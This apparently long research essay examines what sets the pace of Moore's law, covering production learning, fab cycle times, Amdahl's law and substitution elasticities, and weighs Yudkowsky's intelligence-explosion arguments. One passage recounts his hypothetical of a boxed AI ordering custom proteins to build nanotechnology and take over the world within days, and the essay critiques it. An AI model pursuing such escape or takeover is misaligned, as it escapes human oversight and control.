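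*Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) quotes the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's complaint that almost nobody had studied what determined the pattern of Moore's law, and offers a history based partly on interviews with Moore. Mollick argues that the law was a series of different laws under one name. The 1965 version was about cost, but by 1975 technical limits mattered as much. That year, Moore forecast that progress would slow after a new kind of memory chip used up the remaining gains from clever design by about 1980. The chip failed, and the slowdown came almost at once. Mollick also fitted a curve to 43 memory chips sold from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, and found that transistor density doubled about every 26 months. The curve explained 76% of the variation, so progress was steady but far from perfectly smooth.

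Some of the apparent regularity also came from how Moore chose his data. His 1975 graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968 because he included only those near the limit of what manufacturers could produce, and found none in those years. Mollick argues that a graph with the missing chips would look much less regular. Robert Noyce, Moore's Intel co-founder, reprinted the graph in two popular articles in 1977 without explaining the selection, and many readers came to believe in an unbroken trend.

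The target can't explain the early decades. Moore told Mollick that he didn't think anybody was planning their business around his 1975 forecast, or even paying attention to it, though chips had already been improving exponentially for well over a decade. When the industry later adopted a target, it chose roughly the rate that companies were already achieving.

Mollick thinks that Japanese competition then kept the industry on pace. In the late 1970s, American companies developing 64K memory chips tried to include improvements intended for the next generation and fell behind schedule. Japanese companies upgraded their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. Mollick argues that in the past such delays would have postponed the whole generation, because too few other companies could make the chips. This time the chips appeared on schedule, and by 1983 Japanese firms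 had three-quarters of the world DRAM market. Two American companies, Motorola and Texas Instruments, also kept up by quickly redesigning their chips at enormous cost.

This partly supports Yudkowsky's footnote, since companies did spend more to meet a date when the work went badly. However, their rivals set the date, and the first company to sell a new generation gained a great deal because it could increase production and cut its costs before the others arrived. Companies avoided going faster than the curve mainly because ambitious designs took too long to get working. If faster engineers could have finished such a design on time, competition would have encouraged them to do it, and everyone else would have had to follow. An industry target might delay such a speedup but probably couldn't prevent it for long. Like the expectations behind the Phillips curve, the target depends on conditions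 that could change, in this case what companies think their rivals' engineers can do.

IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* argues that physical materials limit how fast people can learn to make smaller circuits, but that consumer demand and leaders' statements about how fast the industry should move also affect the pace. That seems right as a description of the past, but it doesn't establish how much each factor contributed.

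### Learning from production

Another possible driver is the number of chips the industry has made. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that a product's cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Economists usually attribute this pattern, known as Wright's law, to learning by doing, in which workers and engineers find better methods as they make more units.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared Wright's law with a generalised Moore's law, in which the cost of any technology falls exponentially with time. If y is the cost of one unit after inflation, t is time and x is cumulative production, the two laws are

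Moore: y = B e^(−mt)

Wright: y = B x^(−w)

where B, m and w are constants that differ between technologies, and B also differs between the two laws. Under Moore's version the cost depends only on the date, so the authors describe progress as inexorable. Under Wright's version it depends on what people produce.

The researchers collected costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including transistors, DRAM, chemicals, beer and solar panels, over periods of 10 to 39 years. To test a law, they fitted it to the data up to a past date and used it to predict later costs. They repeated this for every combination of dates and measured how far each forecast was from the actual cost. They also tested four other formulas. One, proposed by Goddard, relates cost to annual production and so represents economies of scale, the savings from running larger factories. The others combine or slightly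 modify these laws.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's was nearly as good. The differences between laws were about a tenth as large as the differences between technologies. Based on the fitted averages, a typical forecast with any of the laws was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty. Goddard's formula did worse than Wright's at short range, which suggests that cumulative experience matters in addition to economies of scale. One combination of Wright's and Moore's laws fitted the past well but predicted so badly that the researchers dropped it from the main comparison. They took this as a sign that learning is hard to separate from progress that would have happened anyway.

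Wright's and Moore's laws perform so similarly because production tends to grow exponentially. The economist Devendra Sahal had pointed out the consequence earlier. If cumulative production is x = A e^(gt), where A is a constant and g is its growth rate, then t = ln(x/A)/g. Putting this into Moore's formula gives

y = B (x/A)^(−m/g),

which is Wright's law with w = m/g. Suppose that cost falls at a continuous rate of 30% a year and cumulative production grows at 60%. Then w is 0.5, and each doubling of production cuts the cost by about 29%. Anyone looking at these figures could attribute the decline to either time or production. Nagy and colleagues calculated m/g for each of the 62 technologies and found that it closely matched the w they had measured directly.

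The same identification problem arises with production as with research time. We can distinguish Wright's law from Moore's only when production stops growing at its usual rate. If production growth in the example fell from 60% to 30% a year, Wright's law would predict that the annual decline in cost would slow from 30% to 15%, while Moore's would predict no change. Even then, the cause could run in either direction, because people buy more chips when chips become cheaper, so slower progress can reduce production as well as result from it.

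If progress depends on how many chips the factories have made, as in Wright's law, engineers who think ten times faster won't help much until the factories make more chips. But cumulative production may be a proxy for the effort people have invested, as Nagy and colleagues describe it, and part of that effort is thought. The Lucas critique applies to Wright's law too, because faster engineers might learn more from each batch. Costs would then fall faster at the same level of production, and the old value of w would no longer apply.

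### Observations that would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about three changes, if we take each in its pure form and suppose that nothing else changes.

| What drives progress | Engineers think twice as fast | Chip production grows much faster | Companies abandon the shared target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | No change | No change | No change |
| Researchers' subjective time | Progress up to twice as fast | No change | No change |
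| An industry target | No change until companies revise the target | No change | Progress becomes less regular |
| Cumulative production | No change until production grows | Costs fall faster | No change |

The first change would answer the question most directly, but nobody has been able to make it. The second happens to some extent whenever a war, shortage or slump disrupts production. The most useful disruptions come from outside the industry, because then a technical success or failure can't be the reason production changed. Nagy and colleagues' data included few sharp falls in annual production, which is another reason their test couldn't separate the explanations more clearly.

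Historians would need internal budgets and schedules from companies such as Intel to test whether the industry target shaped the curve. They could check whether managers added staff when engineers ran into trouble, and whether they held back chips that were ready early. If managers often did both, the smoothness of Moore's law would be weak evidence of how difficult the research was. If they added staff but never held chips back, the companies were probably going as fast as they could, and faster engineers would be more likely to help.

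A smaller version of the first test would be to introduce a tool that cuts thinking time in one stage of chip development, while keeping the number of engineers, their equipment and the amount of production the same. If the next generation arrives earlier by about the time saved, thinking time was the limit. If the engineers finish sooner but then wait longer for the next test wafers, something other than thinking time was the limit.

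## Do factories, capital and experiments set the pace instead?

Yudkowsky's opponents think faster-thinking engineers would spend most of the time between chip generations waiting for test wafers to come out of the fab and for someone to fund and build a factory.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made a general argument against the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by thought alone. He called this belief "thinkism" in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on the blog The Technium. He was attacking a scenario in which an AI works out in a few hours how proteins fold, emails orders for custom proteins to laboratories, and has working nanotechnology within days. Kelly expected little to happen the day after such an AI appeared.

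He reasoned that most of what we don't know about the world isn't in the existing literature, so an intelligence that doesn't experiment, build prototypes and fail can have "thoughts but not results". Many experiments take months or years because living cells work slowly. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations can run faster than the real processes, but people still have to check them against reality.

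Kelly accepted that an AI smarter than people would speed up science, and hoped the speedup would be significant. He denied that discoveries would come instantly, but that still allows for a large speedup. A reader commenting on a later copy of Kelly's *Thinkism* objected that experimenting on a good enough model of the world is thinking. How far this applies to chips depends on how many test wafers simulation can replace. Kelly's examples are cells, fusion and particle physics, where experiments are notoriously slow. He doesn't estimate how much of the total time experiments take, but the chip industry publishes some of these figures for its own work.

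### How long a test takes

A wafer spends about 12 weeks in the fab on average, and 14 to 20 weeks if the process is advanced, according to 2021 figures from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, quoted by EmbeddedRelated. It can go through as many as 1,400 steps, and packaging and testing the chips can add another six weeks. More recent figures are similar or higher. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (Van Gerven, 2025) gives 120 days as typical for a 2-nanometre wafer, and Ishimaru, an engineer at the Japanese start-up Rapidus, speaks of nearly six months. Both figures come from presentations by Rapidus, which hopes to attract customers by being faster than its rivals and so has a reason to make the usual time look long.

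A wafer takes this long because it repeats much the same steps for every layer of the chip. Machines coat it, print a pattern on it through a mask, etch the pattern, clean the surface and inspect it. Robert Leachman of the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2017 that an average fab needs 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer. A 28-nanometre chip has 40 to 50 such layers, and he expected a 7-nanometre chip to have 80 to 85, which roughly doubles the time in the fab. The best fabs are faster. TSMC had reached 0.6 days per layer on several processes, according to *Moore's Law Slowing?* (McLellan, 2016).

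EmbeddedRelated explains that wafers spend most of this time queuing for machines. A fab could nearly eliminate the queues by accepting fewer wafers, but then its expensive machines would often stand idle, so the owners tolerate the delay. This weakens the comparison with Kelly's cells, because a manager can speed up an urgent test wafer by moving it to the front of every queue, while nobody can make a cell divide ten times faster. Rapidus promises 50 days for normal wafers and 15 for urgent ones.

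Engineers also need several rounds of tests. Shang-Yi Chiang, who used to run research and development at TSMC, explains in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022) that engineers simulate an idea, run a group of wafers with deliberate variations, measure the results, change the recipe and repeat. Each round is called a learning cycle. Around 2000, a generation of chips took roughly six cycles, plus shorter runs that tested only part of the process. TSMC then needed a year to a year and a half per generation, and its rivals needed two years. That works out to two to three months per cycle at TSMC and four months at its rivals, including the time engineers spent thinking.

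Six cycles of 120 days would take about two years. This is a crude estimate of how long test wafers might take if engineers spent no time thinking between cycles. Modern processes have many more steps, so they may need more than six cycles, but engineers can also test parts of a process in parallel.

### Building the factory and paying for it

SemiWiki quotes TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, as saying that a new chip factory takes two to three years to build, with "no shortcuts", and another one to two years to bring to full output. He was answering a question about Terafab, Elon Musk's plan for a giant chip factory, on a call with investors in 2026.

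Rapidus, which has government support and advertises its speed, hasn't done much better. Converge Digest (2025) reports that it broke ground in September 2023, received its first advanced lithography machine in December 2024 and started its first wafers in June 2025, 21 months after construction began. It had working test transistors 12 days later, which supports its claim about urgent wafers, although a new fab has no queues. Rapidus licensed a design that IBM had announced in 2021 instead of inventing its own process, and Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* says it sent more than 150 engineers to New York State to learn it. Mass production is due in 2027, six years after IBM's announcement, though founding the company took up part of that time.

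Fabs have also become far more expensive. Gwern collected fab prices of $1.5 billion in 1998, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010. When construction began on TSMC's 5-nanometre site in Tainan, Taiwan, Wang reported that the company said it would spend NT$500 billion (about $17 billion) on it. Wang's *TSMC to invest US$60bn in Tainan* reports that TSMC later said it would spend NT$1.86 trillion ($60.5 billion) on its 3-nanometre factory there. These are totals for very large sites, so we can't compare them directly with the older prices. The rise hasn't been steady. An analysis that Gwern quotes found that a fab cost $2 billion in 2003, the same as in the late 1990s, even though fabs could process about twice as many wafers per hour as in the early 1990s.

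Suppose faster engineers had a new process ready every four months and each one needed a $60 billion factory. The factories would cost $180 billion a year, while TSMC planned to spend $56 billion on all its facilities in 2026, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*. The actual cost would be lower because chipmakers reuse equipment. TSMC, for example, is converting some of its 5-nanometre machines to make 3-nanometre chips. Older factories also keep earning money. TSMC's 3-nanometre process was in its fourth year of production in 2025, according to its annual report. But a company that replaced its best process three times a year would have little time to recover the cost of each one before its customers moved on.

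The AI boom has paid for more chip factories, but they still take years to build. Customers want more advanced chips than TSMC can make, and the company has raised its budget. But TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* reports that the company's new 3-nanometre fabs will start volume production in the first half of 2027 in Tainan, in the second half of 2027 in Arizona and in 2028 in Japan. These fabs add capacity for an existing process. A new process can start in an existing building, so construction time delays the first chips of a generation less than it delays large numbers of them.

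Developing a new kind of machine can take much longer than constructing a new building. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print finer patterns than older machines because they use light of a much shorter wavelength. Researchers in Japan made the first images with EUV light in the mid-1980s, ASML delivered prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers started using the technology in volume production only around 2019. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machines have to work in a vacuum with mirrors instead of lenses, and it took years to develop a light source bright enough for a factory. A machine costs about $150 million, according to SemiAnalysis. It estimated that a 3-nanometre wafer needs 30 to 35 EUV exposures, and that a fab with ten machines could therefore process only about 15,000 wafers a month.

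EUV took more than thirty years to develop, but engineers didn't spend all that time waiting for equipment. They had to invent the mirrors, the light source and the coatings, and the companies involved had to decide several times whether to keep paying for the work. We don't know how the time divides between these activities, so the history of EUV fits both the view that researchers set the pace and the view that factories, capital and experiments do. It does show that a chip generation can depend on work that began decades earlier.

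### A generation with no thinking time

We can use these figures to estimate how long a new generation would take if thinking took no time. As in the pure form of the thought experiment, only the engineers' speed changes. They decide on the next step the moment a measurement arrives, while wafer processing, machines and construction crews keep their usual pace. We start counting once the basic transistor design and the necessary machines exist.

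| Stage | Usual pace, one stage after another | Usual pace, fab built during development | Fastest claimed pace, new fab | Fastest claimed pace, fab ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six learning cycles | 24 months | 24 months, during construction | 3 months, during construction | 3 months |
| Building the fab | 24–36 months | 24–36 months | 24 months | None |
| Reaching full output | 12–24 months | 12–24 months | 5.5 months | 5.5 months |
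| Packaging and testing | 1.5 months | 1.5 months | 1.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Total | About 5–7 years | About 3–5 years | About 2.6 years | About 10 months |

The usual pace combines 120-day wafer runs with Wei's figures for fabs. The fastest columns use the 15-day runs that Rapidus promises and the trade association's 24 weeks for perfecting production. Both figures are optimistic. Futurum Group's *Rapidus' IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* says advanced processes now need about a year to reach a commercially acceptable share of working chips, and that Rapidus has yet to show it can meet its targets.

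Tyson (2016) reported that TSMC began work on its 5-nanometre process in December 2015 and planned to launch it about four years later, in the first half of 2020. By October 2016 TSMC was assigning 300 to 400 researchers to its 3-nanometre process, according to Happich's *TSMC Staffing R&D for 3nm Process* (2016), and production started about six years after that. These dates are for the start of production, not full output. If thinking took no time, production in the second column would start when the fab was finished, after two to three years. Instant thinking would therefore bring a generation to production 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

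Even this range probably overstates the effect of thinking, because the remaining time in TSMC's schedule also includes early experiments, waits for new machines and any learning cycles beyond the sixth. But the last column shows that the limit isn't fixed. A company that had a factory ready and let its test wafers skip the queues could finish in less than a year, at great expense, if its engineers could keep up. Thinking time would then matter much more, because engineers could do less of their thinking during other delays.

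The time one generation takes is also different from the time between generations. TSMC had teams working on the 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes at the same time, so it could bring out new processes more often than every four to six years. A company willing to order a fab before the recipe is finished can also build several at once. Construction time then delays every generation by the same amount without lengthening the gap between them.

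The gap between generations depends more on how much of one generation engineers must finish before starting the next. If all six learning cycles had to wait for the previous generation's to finish, the gap would be two years, which is also the interval TSMC gave when it broke ground in Tainan. TSMC's next gap is longer, since its 2-nanometre process entered volume production in 2025 and the successor, A14, is due in 2028.

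The table leaves out the longer research behind a generation. TSMC lists work on transistors that are eight to ten years from use. Some of this research is slow because nobody yet knows what to try, and faster thinkers could help most there. But the research also involves making and measuring devices, and nobody has published a breakdown that would let us add it to the table.

### What happens when instruments become the constraint?

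Yudkowsky anticipated much of this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he argues both sides. He starts with the objection that fast thinking may be useless without fast sensors and hands. Instruments have been improving more slowly than computers, so researchers running on ever faster chips would soon be waiting for clumsy robots to carry out their experiments. He grants that some sciences already work like this. Particle physicists depend on accelerators that take years to build, and astronomers who thought twice as fast would merely be "twice as frustrated about telescope time". Mathematics is at the other extreme because it needs almost no equipment.

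The economic reply is that investors have little reason to pay for much faster instruments as long as thinking is the slowest part of research, and nobody can buy researchers faster brains at present. If researchers thought faster, instruments would become the slowest part, and investors would pay to speed them up.

Rapidus is a small example of this. In conventional fabs, some machines process many wafers together, so wafers wait until a batch is complete. Rapidus wants to process each wafer separately at every step. The idea is at least 25 years old. Ishimaru shows simulations from a conference in 2000 in which it considerably shortened the time wafers spent in the fab. The industry largely kept batch processing because single-wafer machines get through fewer wafers and cost more, as Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* explains. Rapidus is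 betting that AI companies now care enough about speed to pay for it. If engineers thought ten times faster, a shorter wait would be worth even more to them, and chipmakers would have a stronger reason to buy single-wafer machines.

Yudkowsky then gives the counterargument that better instruments are themselves slow to build, whereas an AI can rewrite an algorithm quickly. He compares this delay to one in the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction grew. But about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared only after a delay, when the products of earlier fissions broke down. Without these, the average would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. The delayed neutrons therefore limited how fast the reaction could grow, and it doubled every two minutes. If the neutrons released immediately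 had been enough to give an average of 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

In the same way, an AI might improve its software quickly but still need new hardware to keep improving, so its growth would depend on how fast that hardware arrives. EUV machines and fabs are like the delayed neutrons, because investors can order more of them but have to wait for them to be built. Slow construction controls the pace only if the software improvements can't sustain growth without new hardware, so opponents have to show that they can't. Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to contribute more than better chips. That may be enough for his intelligence explosion, but it doesn't support the claim that faster researchers would make hardware improve in proportion.

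His last reply is that an AI might find a way around slow equipment. He pictures a civilisation of fast thinkers in a box with a slow internet connection, extracting everything it can from existing data and looking for the quickest route to better tools. It wouldn't need its own laboratory, because some companies already make proteins to order within 72 hours. If it could predict protein structures by thought alone, then "molecular nanotechnology is liable to follow very soon thereafter", and the AI could build processors without an ordinary chip factory. He jokes that an AI which took over the world in four days might complain that it had waited 20,000 subjective years for its proteins to arrive. He concludes that fast minds may well spend time waiting, but the total may not look long to people outside the box.

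### What followed protein structure prediction

Kelly had mocked almost the same scenario in 2008, and its first step has since happened. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In 2020, AlphaFold, an AI system built by the company DeepMind, predicted the shapes of most of the proteins in an international contest about as accurately as laboratory measurements could. By 2022, DeepMind and its partners had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Two of AlphaFold's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

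This counts partly against Kelly. Measuring a single structure can take months or years, and a computer now predicts many of them in minutes. However, AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century, together with the sequences of related proteins. Yudkowsky was right that a modern AI would have vast amounts of existing data to learn from. But people had to do slow experiments to produce that data, which was Kelly's point.

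The second step hasn't happened. Biologists use the predictions to plan experiments and look for drugs. Protein designers succeed much more often than they used to, but they still have to make and test their designs in a laboratory. Nearly six years after the contest, nobody has molecular factories that can build a processor, and the chip industry still depends on fabs that take two to three years to build.

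A defender of Yudkowsky can answer that he described a more capable AI than AlphaFold. AlphaFold predicts shapes, but his AI would also have to design molecular machines and plan how to make them. It would be far more intelligent than the people who now use AlphaFold, and it would think much faster. A mind running a million times faster than ours could do six years of human research in about three minutes, if none of it involved waiting. So the fact that human researchers haven't built molecular factories in six years is weak evidence of what such a mind could do in a month.

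That is a fair defence of the general possibility, but not of Yudkowsky's specific claim. He named structure prediction as the obstacle, and once it was removed others remained, including designing proteins that do what the designer wants and testing them in experiments. We don't know how many more obstacles there are, or which of them could be removed by thinking. We also can't infer much about moderate speeds from this defence or from Yudkowsky's original million-fold example. Researchers who thought ten times faster than people would do those six years of thinking in about seven months, but they would still have to wait for the same laboratory results.

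### Do chip laboratories close at night?

Yudkowsky proposes a way to test whether thinking or equipment limits a field. If a laboratory closes at night so that its researchers can sleep, its instruments sit idle, and researchers who didn't need sleep would speed up its work. Astronomers and particle physicists, by contrast, schedule every minute on their instruments. Since most laboratories close at night, he infers that instruments don't limit most areas of research.

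The test should apply to process development, where companies have kept different hours, and not to production fabs, which run day and night. Chiang recalls a dinner at which people from other chipmakers asked how TSMC could develop a generation in a year or a year and a half when they all needed two. He told them that his engineers worked three shifts and theirs only one, so TSMC's test wafers moved through the fab 24 hours a day instead of eight. He said TSMC would still beat them even if they were twice as smart.

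Three shifts can explain all the time TSMC saved only if moving wafers took up a large part of its rivals' two years. If the wafers moved three times as fast and everything else took as long as before, saving six months would require that moving wafers took up nine of the rivals' 24 months, and saving a full year would require 18. Chiang admits that three to one is a little exaggerated, because night shifts aren't very effective. If the wafers moved only twice as fast, moving them must have taken up between 12 and 24 months. By Chiang's own account, TSMC also usually let Intel try a new technique first and adopted it one generation later, so part of the difference may reflect how much easier it is to follow.

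The better-known reports of night work at TSMC date from 2014. *TSMC Accelerates 10nm Process Project With Ambitious Goal* (Liu, 2014), published that July, described the Night Hawk project, in which more than 400 researchers worked in three shifts on the 10-nanometre process for 30% more basic pay and 50% larger bonuses than their colleagues. Electronic Design's *TSMC pressured as it pursues 16-nm technology* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* article about hundreds of engineers on a "newly instituted overnight shift", but connects the shift with the 16-nanometre process instead. Night shifts in research can't have been entirely new if, by Chiang's account, his engineers were working nights around 2000. Perhaps the practice had lapsed, or the company had only now made it a formal programme with extra pay.

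It's hard to say how much time Night Hawk saved. In its report on 2013, before the news of the project, TSMC planned to start risk production of 10-nanometre chips in 2015 and volume production in 2016. (Risk production is an early stage, when the process hasn't yet passed all its tests.) In March 2016 McLellan wrote that risk production was only about to start, so TSMC had missed its 2015 date. TSMC's *Technology Leadership* says the company finished handing the process over to its factories in 2016. The process wasn't ready earlier than originally planned, though it might have been later still without the night shifts.

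By Yudkowsky's test, process development at TSMC looks more like astronomy than like an ordinary laboratory. The company paid a good deal extra to keep its test wafers moving at night, which left no idle nights that researchers who never slept could have used. Faster thinkers could still shorten the pauses in which engineers study one result and plan the next run, but we can't tell from Chiang's figures how long those pauses were.

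TSMC's rivals are better evidence for Yudkowsky. Their wafers sat idle for 16 hours a day because the staff had gone home, so people were holding up the equipment, as he would predict. But the wafers needed someone at night to run the machines and take measurements, as well as someone to think. An engineer who thought ten times faster but still went home at five would have left them idle just as long. The test can't distinguish a delay in thinking from a delay in running the machines. It also can't show whether a laboratory that stops at night has no use for the extra hours or doesn't want to pay night wages.

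TSMC's solution is also a problem for Yudkowsky's argument. He doubted that extra staff would speed up sequential work much, but TSMC hired enough people to work in relays. If Chiang is right, this made a sequence of dependent steps finish sooner, because each shift could pick up where the previous one had stopped. TSMC's rivals hadn't done the same, although night wages cost little compared with a fab. Chiang attributed this to culture and people's willingness to work hard. A customer at Motorola later gathered about 20 of his research and factory managers so that Chiang could explain TSMC's approach to them. If companies can leave a fairly cheap improvement unused for years, money won't always flow to the slowest part of the process as promptly as Yudkowsky's argument requires.

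## What do slowed-down researchers tell us about sped-up ones?

Slower engineers are easier to picture than faster ones. If everyone at a chip company thought ten times slower, an afternoon of debugging would take a week, and the next generation of chips would be years late. Engineers who thought ten times faster would not necessarily bring an equally large gain, because they could save only the time that thinking takes now, whereas slower thinking can delay a project without limit.

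### Amdahl's law

The formula for this comes from computing. The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies the idea to people working with AI agents, gives the usual form. If processors can share a fraction p of the work, N of them finish the job 1/((1 − p) + p/N) times as fast as one does. Adding more processors can never raise this speedup above 1/(1 − p).

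The same arithmetic works for researchers. If thinking takes a share s of development time and becomes k times faster, the new total, as a fraction of the old one, is

(1 − s) + s/k.

Suppose a project takes ten months, of which engineers spend three thinking and seven waiting for wafers and machines, so s is 0.3. Engineers who think ten times faster need 0.3 months for the thinking and finish in 7.3, which saves 2.7 months and makes the project 1.37 times as fast. Even if thinking took no time, the project would take seven months, so the speedup can't exceed 1.43. Engineers who think ten times slower need 30 months for the thinking and finish in 37, which adds 27 months and makes the project take 3.7 times as long.

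Someone can therefore consistently believe that slower researchers would be a disaster and that faster ones would help only a little. The slowed-down case is still informative if we can quantify the delay. If we knew that tenfold slower thinking made a project take 3.7 times as long, we could work out that s was 0.3, and then calculate the gain from faster thinking. But few people who imagine slow engineers have a number in mind for the delay, and "much slower" fits almost any value of s.

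The formula assumes that engineers don't think while they wait. In fact they also think while a wafer is in the fab, which increases the asymmetry. If all three months of thinking fitted into the seven months of waiting, faster engineers would save no time, while engineers who thought ten times slower would need at least 30 months instead of seven.

### When thinking can replace experiments

Amdahl's law also assumes that each project needs a fixed amount of thinking and a fixed number of experiments. But faster engineers might use their extra subjective time to simulate more options and run fewer test wafers. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites John Gustafson's similar 1988 reply to Amdahl that people with more processors may take on more work in the same time instead of finishing the same work sooner.

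Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise 1% relative to the cost of experiments, a company with an elasticity of 0.5 will increase its ratio of experiments to labour by 0.5%. With an elasticity of 2, it will increase the ratio by 2%.

Let L be the amount of thinking per year and K the number of experiments per year, both set to 1 at today's level. The standard formula for the pace of progress, Y, with a constant elasticity σ is

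Y = (s L^ρ + (1 − s) K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

If only thinking speeds up, by a factor of k, then L = k and K stays at 1. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/((1 − s) + s/k), which is Amdahl's law. Every project still needs the same thinking and the same experiments, but the elasticity is above zero because the two take turns, so calendar time saved on thinking becomes available for experiments. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches Y = L^s K^(1 − s), so thinking k times faster multiplies the pace by k^s. For s = 0.3, thinking ten times faster roughly doubles the pace (10^0.3 ≈ 2) and thinking ten times slower roughly halves it, so the effects of speeding up and slowing down are now symmetric.

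| Elasticity (with s = 0.3) | Speedup if thinking is 10 times faster | Largest possible speedup | Slowdown if thinking is 10 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 1.37 | 1.43 | 3.7 |
| 0.7 | 1.63 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 2.0 | No limit | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.7 | No limit | 1.6 |

The asymmetry reverses when the elasticity is above 1, and faster thinking helps more than slower thinking hurts. So we need to know both the elasticity and the share of time spent thinking to infer the effect of speeding researchers up from the effect of slowing them down.

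With s = 0.3, Yudkowsky's researchers, who think a million times faster than people, would be 1.43 times as productive under Amdahl's law. With an elasticity of 1, they would be 63 times as productive, enough to shorten an 18-month doubling to about nine days. The Amdahl figure looks too low, since it holds only if they repeat today's experiments exactly. But an elasticity of 1 implies that thought can replace almost any number of experiments. Engineers who thought ten times faster could then keep up the present pace with 37% of the experiments, and far faster ones would need hardly any.

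Nobody has measured the elasticity for chip development. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, but gives reasons not to rely on such figures. They usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they describe the effect of more workers, not faster or smarter ones. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because companies eventually invent methods that suit the inputs they have. If so, chip engineers who suddenly thought ten times faster might face something like Amdahl's law in their first years and a higher elasticity later.

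### Computers from 1998 and 2018

Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* proposed a different test, which keeps the engineers' minds the same and changes their computers. Suppose Intel's engineers in 2008 had to work with computers from 1998. Or suppose they received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so they could use the computing power without learning how the machines were made. If computing power controlled the pace of research, the old machines would cut progress to roughly its 1998 level, and the new ones might shorten the doubling time from 18 months to 1.8 months.

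Yudkowsky guessed that the doubling time would change to about 19 months with the old computers and 17 with the new ones. He assumed that Intel spent little on computing compared with salaries and factories, though he acknowledged that he had never worked there.

These modest-looking guesses are inconsistent under Amdahl's law. If computers double in power every 18 months, ten years make them about 100 times as powerful. For the 2018 machines to save one month in 18, engineers must have been waiting for their computers about 5.6% of the time. With computers 100 times slower, a doubling would then take almost ten years. Both of Yudkowsky's figures can hold only if the elasticity is about 1, which means that Intel could largely make up for slow computers in some other way.

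The commenter GenericThinker denied that it could. He wrote that modern chips had so many transistors that engineers had to design and test them in software, and that 1998 hardware couldn't have simulated Intel's latest research chips. He added that better simulations had helped the industry move to smaller transistors. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would connect many old machines and still spend only a small fraction of its income on them, but he conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be harder.

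Even if GenericThinker was right, he showed only that Intel's engineers couldn't do without the computers they had. A company can depend completely on a tool and still gain little from a better one. For example, an office might be unable to work without an internet connection but gain little from a faster one.

Jed, who had worked at Intel, including two years in manufacturing process development, gave a more informative answer. He thought more computing power sped up progress a good deal. A chip's slowest chains of circuits limit its speed, and engineers need realistic simulations to find those chains and check their corrections. The better the simulation, the smaller the safety margins they can leave. He added that Intel couldn't easily replace fast processors with many slow ones, because few people could write software that divided the work efficiently.

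When Yudkowsky asked for numbers, Jed separated chip design from process development. He thought that design cycles would shorten almost in proportion to computing power, so computers from ten years ahead would make design hundreds of times faster. His evidence was that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips had become hundreds of times more complex. Process development needed a lot of physical experimentation, much of which wouldn't go faster, so he conservatively assumed no effect there. Since the process determines how many transistors fit on a chip, Intel would have used its new computers mainly to try much more radical designs.

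Jed's estimate for design seems too high, because it leaves almost no time for people to think about what the simulations show. If designers spent even 5% of a cycle thinking, faster computers could never make the cycle more than 20 times as fast. But his distinction explains why both sides could cite the same company as evidence. Computing power could matter a great deal for a chip's performance and much less for its transistor count.

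Another commenter noticed that the industry would soon provide a version of the test, because serial speed had stalled. If Intel needed faster processors to keep up with Moore's law, progress should falter. If engineers learned to spread their simulations over many processors, Intel could buy more of them and progress should speed up. He thought parallel software was unlikely to improve at just the rate needed to keep the law steady. But transistor counts kept doubling about every two years until at least 2021. That fits Yudkowsky's view that computing power wasn't the main limit on transistor counts, although Jed had also expected Intel to manage the transition to parallel processing, because engineers were getting better at parallel software.

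### Using computers and running on them

Yudkowsky had devised the test to answer Tim Tyler, a regular commenter, who held that Moore's law was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. Tyler replied that giving new computers to Intel alone was "the wrong sum". Intel's chips help the people who write its design software, the companies that make other parts of its computers, and everyone who puts useful information online. Culture improves too, so each generation of engineers is better educated than the last. In his view, Moore's law was the visible result of a whole civilisation improving itself, as people had done for millennia.

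This criticism of the test is fair, because to measure the whole effect we would also have to take ten years of computing away from the machine makers, the software companies and the universities. The criticism, like Kitchen's similar point from 1996, also weakens Yudkowsky's prediction that faster engineers would push progress above the old trend, because better tools were already part of that trend.

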